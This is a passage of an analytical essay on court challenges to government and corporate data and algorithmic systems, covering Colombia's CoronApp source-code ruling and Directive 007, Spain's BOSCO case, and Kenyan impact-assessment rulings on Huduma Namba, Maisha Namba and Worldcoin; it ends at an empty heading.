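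Nearly four years after the suit began, the two sides were still arguing about what evidence it could include. The court scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026 on the petitioners' request to add new material, which Meta opposed. Gathimba argues that the Kenyan government, which wants outsourcing jobs, has in effect taken Meta's side.

Other cases have been delayed too. Daniel Motaung, a former content moderator for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over working conditions, and 183 moderators brought a second suit in March 2023 over their dismissal. Meta argued in both cases that Kenyan courts could not hear claims against it, and lost in the Court of Appeal in September 2024. The moderators expected a judge to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026, but allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026) reported that he postponed the rulings without setting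 a new date.

The petitioners' fight to stay in Kenya is still understandable, because a US statute, Section 230, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. allAfrica's *Courts Push Back On Meta's Legal Strategy* describes a suit by the child of a man murdered by a white supremacist in a Charleston church in 2015. The child claimed that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. An appeals court held that a platform keeps its immunity even when it recommends harmful content, so the case ended before trial.

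The Lagos case, by contrast, took 254 days from filing to judgment. The applicants had a much easier task because Meta's terms and privacy policies were in evidence and nobody had to trace a killing to an algorithm. Courts can sometimes reach foreign companies, but a claim about what a company's documents permit is far quicker to prove than one about what its algorithm caused.

### Lawyers, technologists and money

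Most individuals cannot sustain four years of litigation against one of the world's richest companies. In *The Rights Revolution* (1998), the political scientist Charles Epp argued that sustained progress on rights takes more than a good constitution and sympathetic judges. Courts can only decide the cases that reach them, and important cases often need repeated appeals. Bringing and sustaining these cases requires advocacy organisations, committed lawyers and funding, which Epp together called a "support structure".

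Epp compared the United States, Canada, Britain and India. India had a bill of rights and judges eager to hear public interest cases, but its support structure was weak, and in Epp's account its rights revolution stayed limited. Britain had no modern bill of rights in the period Epp studied, yet rights cases increased there as organisations and legal aid grew. One objection is that cause and effect could run the other way, since donors and lawyers have more reason to invest where courts are already receptive. Epp answered partly by pointing to Canada, where much of the support structure was in place before the country adopted its Charter of Rights in 1982.

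Health litigation in South Africa supports this argument, since the Treatment Action Campaign was the kind of organisation Epp had in mind, but most Colombians who file health tutelas have no such organisation supporting them. Epp's theory probably fits AI cases better than it fits ordinary health claims, even in a country with an easy procedure, because AI cases have no equivalent of the doctor's prescription.

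Nothias reports that the same Kenyan law firm, Nzili and Sumbi Advocates, and the same British nonprofit, Foxglove, supported all three Kenyan suits against Meta. Katiba Institute is also a repeat litigant, having challenged Kenya's digital identity card and the iris scans of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project. These organizations can reuse arguments and contacts from earlier cases, while a person suing once cannot.

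Similar organisations work elsewhere. The Internet Freedom Foundation in India supported a suit over police facial recognition in Telangana, brought by an activist whom officers had photographed in the street. In Colombia, Fundación Karisma's digital security laboratory examined CoronApp in 2020. The cost of such cases to these groups is hard to establish, but the money awarded to a winner may cover little of it. In Lagos, the judge granted one million naira in legal costs, well under $1,000.

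Organisations in poorer countries often rely on foreign foundations for funding, and the foundations' priorities change. In India the government can also stop an organisation from receiving money from abroad, and the Internet Freedom Foundation raises its funds mainly from Indian donors. ALT Advisory warns that the terms of a grant can push lawyers to file before a case is ready.

By February 2024, the NewTech Litigation Database, which Palmiotto and Ozkul developed for a Hertie School research project, contained 50 cases about public bodies' use of new technology, 15 of them on migration. They found that civil society organisations and activists had taken most of the action, while the people affected had started little of it. Most of the court challenges relied on human rights, mainly privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. Some claimants also complained that secrecy prevented them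 from defending themselves.

The collection has only fifty cases from around the world, and it depends on what the project's national contributors found. It also leaves out suits that concern only private companies, such as the ones against Meta. The examples Palmiotto and Ozkul discuss come mostly from Europe, where data protection authorities can investigate complaints without charging a fee or requiring a lawyer. That cheaper route may not exist in a weak regulatory state.

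In Brazil's private disputes, by contrast, individuals do sue over AI when the harm is obvious and the remedy is money. The law firm TozziniFreire found 140 decisions on compensation claims over AI failures, many of them about fraud detection, facial recognition or products removed from online marketplaces. According to Biometric Update's *Brazilians are winning court claims for AI failures, including on facial recognition*, appeal courts upheld 64% of the claims. A seller whose products disappear from a website notices at once and can estimate the loss. Organisations matter most when the harm is hidden or when the aim is to change the whole system.

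AI cases also need technologists, whom Epp had little reason to include in 1998. Privacy International employs its own. For the ankle-tag cases, its staff bought similar tags and wore them for months to compare the recorded locations with where they had been. Smaller groups have to borrow expertise. In Germany, the lawyers who challenged the phone searches worked with Anna Biselli, a journalist and computer scientist who had already filed many information requests. Biselli asked the asylum authority for its data protection impact assessments, the written analyses of the risks its system posed. After a long wait the authority refused, and the team, still short of capacity even with her help, missed the deadline for challenging the refusal in court.

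## Forcing the state to reveal how its software works

In Colombia, a citizen met the same kind of refusal as the German lawyers, but he got to court in time and won. On 6 August 2020, Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía asked the Agencia Nacional Digital (AND), the government's digital agency, for the source code and version history of CoronApp, the official Covid-19 app. Source code is the text programmers write to tell a computer what to do, and the version history records each change to that text.

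The app followed a phone's location and used Bluetooth and wifi to trace contact with infected people. Users also reported their own and their families' symptoms. By December 2020 the app had about 13.5 million downloads and 3.8 million active users. Upegui argued that the public needed the code to check how the app handled the data it collected.

### Four and a half years for one answer

According to Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025), the AND refused on 14 October, saying that publication could expose users' personal information and that the app was still under development. Upegui asked it to reconsider, pointing out that he had not requested anyone's data and that the agency could leave out anything confidential. On 6 November the agency refused again and added that the National Health Institute held the copyright. Upegui filed a tutela on 11 December.

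Two courts ruled against him within eleven weeks. The first judge said the authorities were right to be cautious because it was technically unclear whether publication would endanger users' data. The appeal court asked its own computer staff, who reported that the code contained no personal data but that publishing it might reveal flaws nobody had found or fixed. The court decided that this possibility was enough to rule against him.

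The Constitutional Court selected the case for review in June 2021 because the question was new. The judges brought in the health ministry, which had taken over the app, and put technical questions to the agencies, universities and civil-society groups. They ruled for Upegui on 26 February 2025, three years and eight months after selecting the case. By then the government had replaced CoronApp with another app, Minsalud Digital, at the end of 2021 and had withdrawn that one too. A tutela can get a patient an operation within weeks, but this one was decided too late to help the public scrutinise CoronApp while millions of people had it on their phones.

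### Who has to prove the harm

The case turned on the burden of proof. Under Colombia's transparency statute, Law 1712 of 2014, a public body that withholds information must show that:

- it is pursuing a legitimate aim;
- the information falls under an exception listed in the statute;
- disclosure would cause present, probable and specific harm;
- that harm would outweigh the public interest in disclosure.

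Upegui therefore didn't have to prove that the code was safe to publish. He also benefited from the principle of maximum disclosure, under which access is the rule, exceptions are narrow and a judge who is in doubt must rule in favor of disclosure. The lower courts had instead treated their own technical uncertainty as a reason for secrecy. Judges will often be uncertain about software, so this principle could determine the outcome of many later cases.

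The court rejected most of the agencies' objections without having to consider whether disclosure would cause harm. The statute makes an exception for trade secrets but not for copyright, and the court held that the two are different. In any case, a public body owned the rights. The public health exception applies only where another law expressly forbids access, and none did. The agencies' promise to publish a final version also failed as an objection, because an app that needs constant updates has no final version.

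The copyright argument was also weak because programmers had built the Android version from free software, under a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. AND said that less than 6% of the original code remained, but engineers from the Politécnico Grancolombiano, a university in Bogotá, replied that the percentage made no difference.

The objection about personal data was the only one that fitted an exception, but the judges found the risk hypothetical. An app's users' data should be stored in separate, protected databases, and the agency could remove any passwords from the code before releasing it. Criminals don't need an app's code to make a fake copy that tricks people. In 2022, AND itself had told the court that safeguards could protect the data after publication. Other governments had published their apps' code, and a European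 Union study of 27 national contact-tracing apps found that 25 were open source.

AND had also argued that publishing the code would let attackers exploit vulnerabilities that still existed. This was its most serious argument, because publishing the code of a badly built system can make it easier to attack, at least until someone repairs it. But the agency was also admitting that an app with 13.5 million downloads was insecure. The court answered that the authorities had a duty to secure the data anyway, and that outside experts who could read the code might help them find the flaws.

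The judges held that government code is in principle public information, but that an agency may sometimes release only part of it, attach conditions or give an explanation instead. The "meaningful" transparency they described requires enough information for people to understand and assess the system, but not necessarily full disclosure. Agencies may still have grounds to withhold code to protect national security or trade secrets.

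Upegui's route, the tutela, is not available when an agency refuses a request on grounds of national security, defence or foreign relations. The statute sends those disputes to the administrative courts, so someone who asks how an intelligence service's software works may have to use a less accessible procedure.

### From one man's request to Directive 007

The court gave the health ministry 15 working days to hand over the code of the Android and iPhone versions, with their full history, and to tell Upegui whether any app still used it. The judges cited research showing at least 111 automated decision systems in use or on trial in Colombian public bodies, and noted that the country had no binding rules on how to disclose them. In their fourth order, they also told AND, the Inspector General and the Ombudsperson to issue guidelines on algorithmic transparency within six months.

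The Inspector General supervises and disciplines public officials, and the Ombudsperson promotes human rights. On 30 September 2025 they issued *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (Procuraduría General de la Nación y Defensoría del Pueblo, 2025). It covers every public body at every level of government, as well as private companies that provide public services. It applies to AI systems, other automated decision systems, and apps that collect sensitive data to track people, as CoronApp did.

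The directive imposes more duties on systems where the stakes are high, including software that allocates benefits or jobs, predicts crime or fraud, profiles people, infers emotions, diagnoses disease, or supports services for children and other vulnerable groups.

| Duty | Systems | What the body must do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic notice | All | Publish the system's name, purpose, role, stage, types of data, developer and contacts for questions and objections; update this yearly |
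| Fuller notice | High-stakes | Also publish the decision criteria, the reason for automating, safeguards, the objection procedure, and the type and origin of any training data |
| Impact analysis | High-stakes | Analyse risks before launch and publish the main findings |
| Warning to users | Chatbots and virtual assistants | Tell people before the conversation starts that they are dealing with an automated system |
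| Retirement notice | Suspended or discontinued | Publish the date and the reasons within three months |
| Code requests | All | Decide case by case whether to release the code or explain in plain language how the system decides |
| Yearly survey | All | Report to the Inspector General and the Ombudsperson, who must publish the combined results each March |
| Contracts | Any under contract | Include clauses urging suppliers to provide the required information |

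*Main duties, from Procuraduría General de la Nación y Defensoría del Pueblo.*

The directive is stronger than a voluntary code but weaker than a statute with an enforcement agency. By its own definition, a directive binds the public administration but does not directly create rights or obligations the way an individual administrative decision does. It sets no penalty of its own for an agency that publishes nothing, though the Inspector General can discipline officials who break the law. To force disclosure, a citizen would have to rely on the transparency statute and the constitutional right behind it, as Upegui did, and cite the directive as evidence of what the two require.

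In Karisma's *Comentarios* on the draft, the Colombian digital rights group judged it complete and potentially useful, but raised seven objections. The main one was that nothing in the text would make agencies comply. Karisma suggested that the Constitutional Court supervise the order itself, with technical sessions at which officials would make specific commitments. The group also objected that:

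- the draft lacked specific rules for contracts;
- it said too little about how narrowly to read the exceptions that agencies use to refuse requests;
- it listed copyright first among its guiding principles, although the court had just rejected copyright as a reason for secrecy;
- its duty to explain systems covered only their implementation, leaving out development, purchase and use;
- that duty was owed only to citizens whom a system affected, which left out journalists and watchdogs;
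- it said that agencies "may" adopt safeguards such as impact analyses, where it should have said "must".

The final text is better on several of these points. Copyright is no longer a guiding principle, safeguards for high-stakes systems are compulsory, and agencies must be able to explain a system from development onwards. The contract clause is weak, though, because suppliers are only urged to provide information and can decline. An agency could then have a duty to publish facts it doesn't have.

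The final directive appears to retreat from the judgment in one respect. The statute requires an agency to prove that disclosure would cause "present" harm, and AND lost largely because it feared harm that might happen in the future. The directive's test accepts "present or future" harm. A directive cannot amend a statute, so a judge should ignore the added words. But officials answering later requests will probably consult the directive, and may use those words to refuse disclosure.

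### Evidence of compliance in 2026

There is no public sign that the ministry gave Upegui the code, though it could have done so without announcing it. The judgment did not set up a special chamber like the one that supervises compliance with T-760. The judge who first heard a tutela claim normally enforces the order, and here that is the court that originally rejected Upegui's claim.

*Principio de Transparencia Algorítmica en el sector público* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 30 March 2026 as the deadline for complying with the directive. At least one institution, the central bank (Banco de la República), met it. The bank has posted a downloadable inventory of its algorithmic systems that cites the directive, on a page last modified on the day of the deadline. Central banks are among the best-staffed public bodies in any country, so this is little evidence of whether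 small municipalities complied.

Other agencies have at least mentioned the subject. In May 2026 the internal control office of the Victims' Unit, which serves people harmed by the country's armed conflict, asked the unit's technology managers for evidence about their use of AI. The resulting audit, UARIV (2026), lists algorithmic transparency among the challenges of adopting AI. Colombia Compra Eficiente, the state procurement agency, included the directive in its July study of AI purchasing, *Diagnostico sobre la Contratacion Publica de Soluciones Tecnologicas que incorporan Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), but listed it among "strategic instruments" rather than in the section on the regulatory framework. Neither document shows that agencies are publishing what they must.

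The yearly survey should eventually settle the matter. Agencies have until 5 February to answer it, and the results are due on 5 or 6 March. No results seem to have appeared in 2026, but the first due date fell more than three weeks before the compliance deadline, so March 2027 will be a fairer test. If no results appear then either, the offices responsible for enforcing the directive will be in breach of it themselves.

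Even a complete register would give claimants only some of the information they need. Juan David Gutiérrez (2026) counted 83 public registers of government algorithms worldwide, of which 75 were active. The registers most often list a system's name, purpose, responsible office, technical design and stage of development. A claimant can learn from such an entry that a system exists and whom to sue, but not whether her own score was right.

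### Spain's electricity discount

Spain's Supreme Court decided a similar dispute on 11 September 2025, less than three weeks before the Colombian directive. The dispute concerned BOSCO, software that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a nonprofit that investigates public institutions, asked for the source code in 2018 after finding that the program was rejecting some people who were entitled to the discount. The court ordered the government to provide the code, dismissing objections about intellectual property and security much as the Colombian judges had.

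The cases differed mainly in what had happened before they reached a judge. Spain has an independent transparency council that rules on refused requests. In 2019 it told the ministry to release BOSCO's technical specification and test results, but allowed it to withhold the code. Civio therefore already had part of the information when it went to court, and the dispute was much narrower. Upegui had no equivalent body to turn to, and had none of the information when he began his tutela.

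The remedies also differed. The Spanish judges could rule on one program and leave general rules to others, because the European Union's AI Act and data protection law already regulate automated systems. Colombia had weaker regulators, and its court found no binding national rules, so the court went further and ordered other institutions to write some.

But stronger agencies did not make Spain faster or more open at every stage. Civio waited about seven years, compared with Upegui's four and a half, and the Supreme Court eventually rejected the specialist council's position. The EU's AI Act also protects the confidentiality of code, as the Colombian judges noted, and requires providers to show it only to a supervisory authority in certain cases. Public pressure worked faster than either lawsuit. Spain's government published the code of its own pandemic app, Radar Covid, in September 2020,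 a month after Upegui made his request.

### What source code cannot show

Source code is most useful for programs like BOSCO, which is supposed to apply the regulations that define who qualifies for the discount. A programmer can compare the code with the regulations line by line and find errors in how the software treats, for example, a widow's pension. Reading CoronApp's source code could have revealed what data the app collected and where it sent them, but not whether its alerts prevented infections.

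The code for a statistical model may contain almost nothing of interest. For example, a program might estimate how poor a household is and grant a benefit to any household that scores below 50. Its code might multiply each fact about the household by a number from a separate file, add up the results and compare the total with 50. Someone who had the code but not the file could not calculate any household's score.

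The file of numbers still wouldn't show whether the program is fair. Suppose that 10,000 poor families apply in the cities and 10,000 in the countryside, and the program wrongly rejects 500 of the urban families and 2,000 of the rural ones. This could happen even though the program uses the same arithmetic for everyone and its code never mentions where a family lives. To find the disparity, a researcher needs records of who applied and what the program decided, as well as reliable information on how poor each family was. The training data might help explain the disparity, for example if the model's developers had surveyed mostly urban homes. The government may not have the information on actual poverty, in which case no disclosure order can produce it.

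The Colombian judges partly recognized this problem. They wrote that even an expert may be unable to foresee an algorithm's effects from technical documents, so accessibility means allowing outside audits. The directive is weaker on this point because it requires an impact analysis before launch, when there are no results to examine, but makes audits of a running system optional. An agency that audits a high-stakes system must publish the results, which gives officials worried about the findings a reason not to commission an audit.

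Sisbén, the national system that sorts Colombian households into four groups and influences their access to social programmes and health services, would be a good test. Karisma has studied it since 2020 and reports that its classification algorithm is still secret. Because Sisbén is used to allocate benefits, it should be subject to the directive's fuller notice. But agencies only have to describe their decision criteria in general terms, and the description must not compromise trade secrets, intellectual property or security. An agency might satisfy that duty by listing factors without their weights, which would leave a family unable to work out why it was put in the wrong group.

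The court was not very worried that people would game the system, which is the usual argument for keeping such weights secret. It reasoned that a robust system can withstand gaming, and that openness can even improve behaviour, since more people may pay their taxes on time if they know a lending algorithm rewards it. The tax example does not carry over to a poverty score, because a family can hide its refrigerator from a surveyor without becoming any poorer. For systems like poverty scores, giving the weights and outcome records to independent auditors may be better than publishing everything. The judges cited Canada as an example of inspection without publication. Privately owned decision software can stay out of public view there, but the government keeps the right to inspect and audit it.

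Someone also has to be able to read what the state discloses. In Upegui's case, volunteers including the university's engineers, Karisma and the regional group Derechos Digitales explained to the judges what source code is and why it differs from a database. Examining thousands of files and several years of changes is a much larger job, and few organisations in the region are equipped to do it. Those that are can sometimes investigate a system without its code, as Karisma's laboratory did with CoronApp. Journalists later reconstructed the model behind Kenya's health insurance premiums.

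The directive may make this work harder. Anyone who receives source code must sign an undertaking not to use it commercially or to cause harm, which seems reasonable. They must also undertake not to "reproduce, distribute or present" it as their own, which officials could read as a ban on plagiarism only or on sharing the code at all. The court had suggested only that a recipient might have to tell the agency before passing the code to someone else. Under the stricter reading, a citizen who won a case like Upegui's could not show the code to the engineers who had helped him win it.

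## Halting a system until its risks are assessed

Colombia's directive requires agencies to analyse the risks of a high-stakes system before launch, but it doesn't stop an agency that skips the analysis from launching anyway. Kenya's High Court, by contrast, has in several cases since 2021 treated this kind of analysis, a data protection impact assessment, rather like a licence, so an operator may not run a system until it has carried out a valid assessment.

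Section 31 of Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires an organisation to carry out an assessment "prior to the processing" of personal data if the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the planned processing and its purpose, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. A judge needs no technical knowledge to see that this document doesn't exist. Claimants don't have to prove that the system makes mistakes or has harmed anyone, only that the operator started processing data before completing the assessment.

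The comparison with a licence is imperfect. A licensing authority checks applicants before they begin, but an operator writes its own impact assessment, and a court may never look at it unless somebody sues.

### Huduma Namba

In January 2019 the Kenyan government introduced a national biometric identity scheme, popularly known as Huduma Namba. Every citizen aged six or over and every foreign resident was to get a number and a card, which they would need for services such as schooling, housing and health care. *High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system* (Cullen, 2020) reports that three organisations challenged the scheme, including the Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long struggled to get identity papers.

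In April 2019 the court let the government keep collecting data while the case continued, provided that nobody had to register. The government then ran a mass registration drive, and by early 2020 the database reportedly held almost 40 million people.

On 30 January 2020, in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), the High Court of Kenya struck down the collection of DNA and of the GPS coordinates of people's homes, calling this "intrusive and unnecessary". It allowed the rest of the scheme to go ahead once the state had enacted "an appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework". The court rejected the discrimination claim. It accepted that the scheme might exclude some people from services, but did not consider this a reason to strike it down.

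Parliament had passed the Data Protection Act while the case was pending. On 18 November 2020 the interior minister announced the rollout of the cards, although the government had not carried out an impact assessment. Katiba Institute, the constitutional litigation group, sued together with the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai.

In the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021), Justice Jairus Ngaah held that the Act applied to the government's data collection in the spring of 2019, months before the Act took effect. Courts normally presume that a law doesn't apply to the past, usually because it is unfair to impose new duties on people retroactively. But Ngaah reasoned that the state already had a constitutional duty to protect privacy, and the Act only gave effect to it. He said the government had put "the cart before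 the horse" by collecting the data first and had to accept the consequences.

Afronomicslaw (2022) concludes more broadly from this reasoning that if the duty to assess risks comes from the right to privacy, a state may owe an assessment as a matter of human rights. This would help claimants in countries that have a privacy right but no equivalent of section 31. This reading of the judgment is ambitious, though, because Ngaah still relied on the statute to identify what the government had failed to do.

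Immaculate Kassait, the Data Commissioner, sided with the government and argued that the claimants should have complained to her office before going to court. Ngaah agreed about Ghai, whose own data were at stake and who had not asked the court to exempt him from that step. But Katiba Institute could sue directly, because the Act's complaints procedure is open only to people whose data are involved, and the institute had none in the system. Oddly, an organisation with no data in the system therefore has an easier route to court than the people registered in it.

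On 14 October 2021 Ngaah quashed the rollout and ordered the government to carry out an assessment before processing the data or issuing cards. Officials had by then reported spending 10 billion shillings (about $90 million) on the scheme and issuing more than 10 million cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. The government asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the orders. The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety* reports that the judges refused, finding that the state was already complying and had applied too late.

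### Maisha Namba: two halts, both lifted

President William Ruto's government abandoned Huduma Namba and introduced Maisha Namba, which consists of a personal number, a card with a chip, a digital ID and a master population register. Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* describes how Justice John Chigiti halted it in December 2023. As with Huduma Namba, the case involved Katiba Institute, and the court halted the system for lack of an impact assessment.

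Chigiti later set his order aside because, according to The Standard's *High Court lifts order stopping Maisha Namba rollout*, he had learned of a similar case in another division of the High Court.

Another organisation, Haki na Sheria Initiative, then brought its own petition. On 25 July 2024 Justice Lawrence Mugambi granted a conservatory order, which in Kenya halts a measure until the case is decided. According to The Star's *Court rescinds earlier orders blocking maisha namba rollout* (2024), one of his reasons was that the damage would be hard to remedy if the court later found the scheme unconstitutional. He lifted the order 18 days later.

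Mugambi gave two grounds for changing course. The first was that the government had shown that suspending registration had a "very direct and immediate negative impact on very large populations" (Walter, 2024, *Court overturns orders blocking Maisha Namba rollout*). The second was that the court had already decided the question of the rollout in Katiba Institute's earlier case and could not reopen it, as allAfrica reported.

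Neither reported reason for lifting the halts was that a judge had read an assessment and found it adequate. The Maisha Namba scheme has continued since, and had reached 1.7 million cards by July 2026 (Diarra, 2026, *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*).

### Iris scans for cryptocurrency

The High Court's strictest order was against Worldcoin, a private project that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alex Blania co-founded in 2019 to give people digital proof that they are human. It scanned their faces and irises with a metal sphere called the Orb and gave them tokens of its own cryptocurrency in return. In Kenya the tokens were worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from a research centre at Strathmore University, cites a count of more than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the launch, a quarter of the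 project's users worldwide.

The regulator had known about the project well before the crowds formed in the summer of 2023. Its officials discovered in March 2022 that Tools for Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin, was collecting sensitive data without being registered. On 23 June they told the company to restrict its processing for at least 60 days, and until it gave a clear legal basis. On 14 September the company's lawyers emailed back that it would go ahead. The next day the regulator gave the company's German arm a certificate of registration.

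Justice Kanyi Kimondo wrote in the High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation (Worldcoin)* (2024) that that certificate "became the foundation" for the mass collection that followed. The regulator told the company to stop in May 2023 and cancelled the certificate in September. Kimondo thought the cancellation and the later enforcement notice were an attempt to cover up negligence, since the data had already left the country. According to a letter from the company, the iris codes were in the United States and the images were in Italy or South Africa.

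Katiba Institute and four other organisations had meanwhile brought their own case in August 2023. Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya decided it on 5 May 2025 in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The defendants included the American and German companies, two offshore entities and a Kenyan agent, Platinum De Plus, which objected that such orders apply only to public bodies. Aburili replied that Kenya's bill of rights also binds private persons, so courts can make these orders against a company that violates it.

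The companies maintained that they had submitted an impact assessment and updated it. The regulator, now on the same side as Katiba Institute, argued that the document fell short of the legal requirements. Aburili accepted the regulator's account, and her order treats an inadequate assessment the same as a missing one. This is an important extension of the Huduma ruling, because otherwise a company could comply by submitting any document with the right title. But she gave the assessment only one sentence in her reasoning and did not explain what was wrong with it, so companies still have little guidance on what an adequate assessment requires.

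She discussed consent at much greater length. She held that to give informed consent, people must know which data the company is collecting and why, how it will use and share the data, what the risks are, and that they can withdraw. The company's disclosures were vague, and agents had sometimes installed the app and accepted the terms on a user's behalf. The project had also relied on one act of consent for many kinds of processing, although Kenyan regulations require separate consent for each.

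Her argument about the payment is weaker. She said that people might feel pressured by an "irresistible incentive", especially if they were poor and did not know their rights, and concluded from this that nobody had consented freely. But people do many things for money that they would not otherwise do, and a $50 payment doesn't by itself make the choice unfree. Payment combined with poor information is a better reason for doubt, since somebody who needs the money has less reason to ask questions. The order forbids the company from obtaining consent by offering Worldcoin, but leaves open whether a cash payment with a full explanation would be lawful.

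Aburili made three kinds of order, two of which Ngaah had also used against the government in 2021.

| Order | Effect | Huduma Namba, 2021 | Worldcoin, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Forbids future conduct | Not granted | No collecting, processing or transferring Orb data without an adequate assessment, or with consent induced by Worldcoin; the offshore entities and the agent must also register |
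| Certiorari | Cancels a decision | Cancelled the decision to roll out the cards | Cancelled the decision to collect, process or transfer the data |
| Mandamus | Compels an act | Carry out an assessment before processing data and rolling out cards | Erase the biometric data within seven days, under the regulator's supervision |

*From the High Court of Kenya's judgments in the two cases.*

Worldcoin had to destroy its data, while the government could keep a database of almost 40 million people and assess the risks afterwards. The difference is probably defensible. The government had relied on a statute for its authority to collect identity data, and it had missed a procedural step that it could still take. Worldcoin relied on consent, and once the judge found the consent invalid, it had no legal basis for holding the scans. Still, the government received the more lenient remedy even though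 its case affected about a hundred times as many people.

The claimants also asked Aburili to order the authorities to issue guidelines on the commercial use of personal data, which would have applied beyond Worldcoin. She refused because the regulator had shown that it was working on the matter and that the Act needed amending.

### Eight months to confirm a seven-day order

The deadline for deleting the data was 12 May 2025. According to Nairobi Law Monthly, the regulator announced on 20 January 2026, 260 days after the judgment, that the company had complied.

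Part of the delay came from a dispute about whether any data was left to delete. Soon after the ruling, the government disclosed an affidavit in which the company claimed to have deleted all the biometric data in 2023. Biometric Update's *Kenyan MPs want proof of biometric data deletion claim by World* reports that members of parliament asked who was responsible for checking the claim, and that officials promised independent verification.

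The company's claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier case. On 14 August 2023 a judge barred it from losing, modifying or otherwise dealing with the data. On 1 September the company wrote that all the data were securely stored, and in January 2024 Kimondo ordered it to preserve them for the investigation. If the company deleted everything in the last months of 2023, it probably broke the judge's order, and the data no longer existed when Kimondo ordered it to preserve them. It may instead have deleted some kinds of data and kept others.

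The regulator also had to supervise a deletion on foreign servers. Nation's *Worldcoin* reports that by November 2025 the regulator's officials had travelled to Germany to oversee it, and that the court then gave the regulator seven days to file a public confirmation. Nobody has published a full explanation of the months in between, but the regulator's limited staff, the company's claim that the deletion was complete, and the storage of data in several countries would account for much of the time.

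*Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026) quotes the announcement, which confirms that the company "has deleted all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens". The announcement, as quoted, does not explain how officials made sure that no copies remained in the other countries where the company had stored data. The deletion order covered only the data, not any software that the company might have improved with them.

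Katiba Institute welcomed the outcome and credited the regulator with ensuring full compliance. The result is better than most claimants get against a foreign technology company, but the confirmation came two and a half years after the mass sign-ups, and the police inquiry ended without charges. The project can return to Kenya if it registers, carries out an adequate assessment and obtains valid consent.

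### Buenos Aires: looking inside the system

The court in the Buenos Aires facial recognition case did something the Kenyan judges had not. It had experts examine the system itself.

The city began using the software in 2019 to compare live camera footage with a national list of people wanted by the courts. Errors in the list soon caused problems. That year, the software correctly recognized Guillermo Ibarrola's face, but the list had his identity number in the record for a wanted man with the same name. Ibarrola spent six days in custody as a result.

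After the digital rights group ODIA sued, Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022 and ordered an inspection. The inquiry found that the city had asked the national identity registry for biometric data millions of times, although the list of fugitives had only tens of thousands of names. Some of those requests may have had other purposes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report queries about more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, which are harder to justify.

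The case passed to another judge, Elena Liberatori, who ruled in September 2022 that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally because it had not put the legal safeguards in place, including a working oversight commission and a prior study of the system's impact. An appeal court upheld the ruling in April 2023, but allowed the city to restart the system once the oversight bodies were functioning and someone had checked whether the software worked differently for people with different personal characteristics.

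The halt is conditional, as in Kenya, but the condition is more demanding because the court required evidence of how the software performs as well as a document about its risks. In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard still treated the declaration of unconstitutionality as the outcome of the case, so the city appears to have no judicial permission to run the system.

The inspection also shows that an assessment before launch might have revealed little. An honest assessment in 2019 would have described a system that searched only for fugitives, because that was the plan. Someone had to read the records of what officials had done to discover that they were also looking up other people.

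### Telangana: a petition without a halt

In May 2021, during a Covid-19 lockdown, police in the Indian city of Hyderabad stopped an activist, S. Q. Masood, told him to remove his mask and photographed him. He worried that they would use the picture for facial recognition, so he challenged the technology through public interest litigation in the High Court of Telangana state. In January 2022 the judges asked the state to respond.

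The petition appears to be still pending nearly five years later. There is no reported judgment on whether the police may use the technology, and the court has not suspended its use. In August 2022 the state opened a large police command centre in Hyderabad to monitor camera feeds. Police can keep adding equipment while a case like this is pending, so a judge who later ruled against them would have to order more of it switched off.

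Masood's lawyers had no equivalent of section 31 to rely on. India had no comprehensive data protection law in force when he sued, so they argued mainly from the constitutional right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised in 2017. Under that ruling, the state must show that any intrusion on privacy has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. Those questions are harder to decide than whether an impact assessment exists, and judges have more reasons to wait for evidence before ruling on them. Parliament passed a data protection act in 2023, but it requires impact assessments only from organisations that the government designates as significant, and it lets the government exempt its own agencies.

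The missing statute can't be the whole explanation, since the judges could have suspended the system while they considered the constitutional question. Without such an order, the state loses nothing by delaying. In Kenya and Buenos Aires, the halt gave the government a reason to get the case resolved quickly.

### When an assessment becomes paperwork

An assessment is easy to check for, which is also its main weakness as a safeguard. An agency that has lost a case can hire a consultant, obtain a document with the four required parts and carry on as before. The Huduma order was especially open to this because the government had already collected the data and spent most of the money, which gave officials a strong reason to write a favourable assessment.

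Someone competent has to review the assessment critically, and in Kenya that is the regulator's job. Aburili's finding against Worldcoin rested largely on the regulator's evidence. But in 2021 the same office had opposed the lawsuit over the government's identity cards, and in 2022 it had registered Worldcoin. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, but a regulator may find it easier to condemn a foreign company's assessment than its own government's. A judge who wants an independent view of a state system may have to appoint experts, as the court in Buenos Aires did.

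An impact assessment can also draw attention away from what people were worried about. The Nubian Rights Forum feared that its members would lose access to schools and clinics because they lacked the papers to register. Section 31 mainly covers risks to people whose data an organisation processes, and someone who cannot register has no data in the system. The Act mentions "other persons concerned" only in connection with safeguards. A government could therefore write a careful assessment of encryption and access controls that barely mentions exclusion.

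### A new name for the scheme

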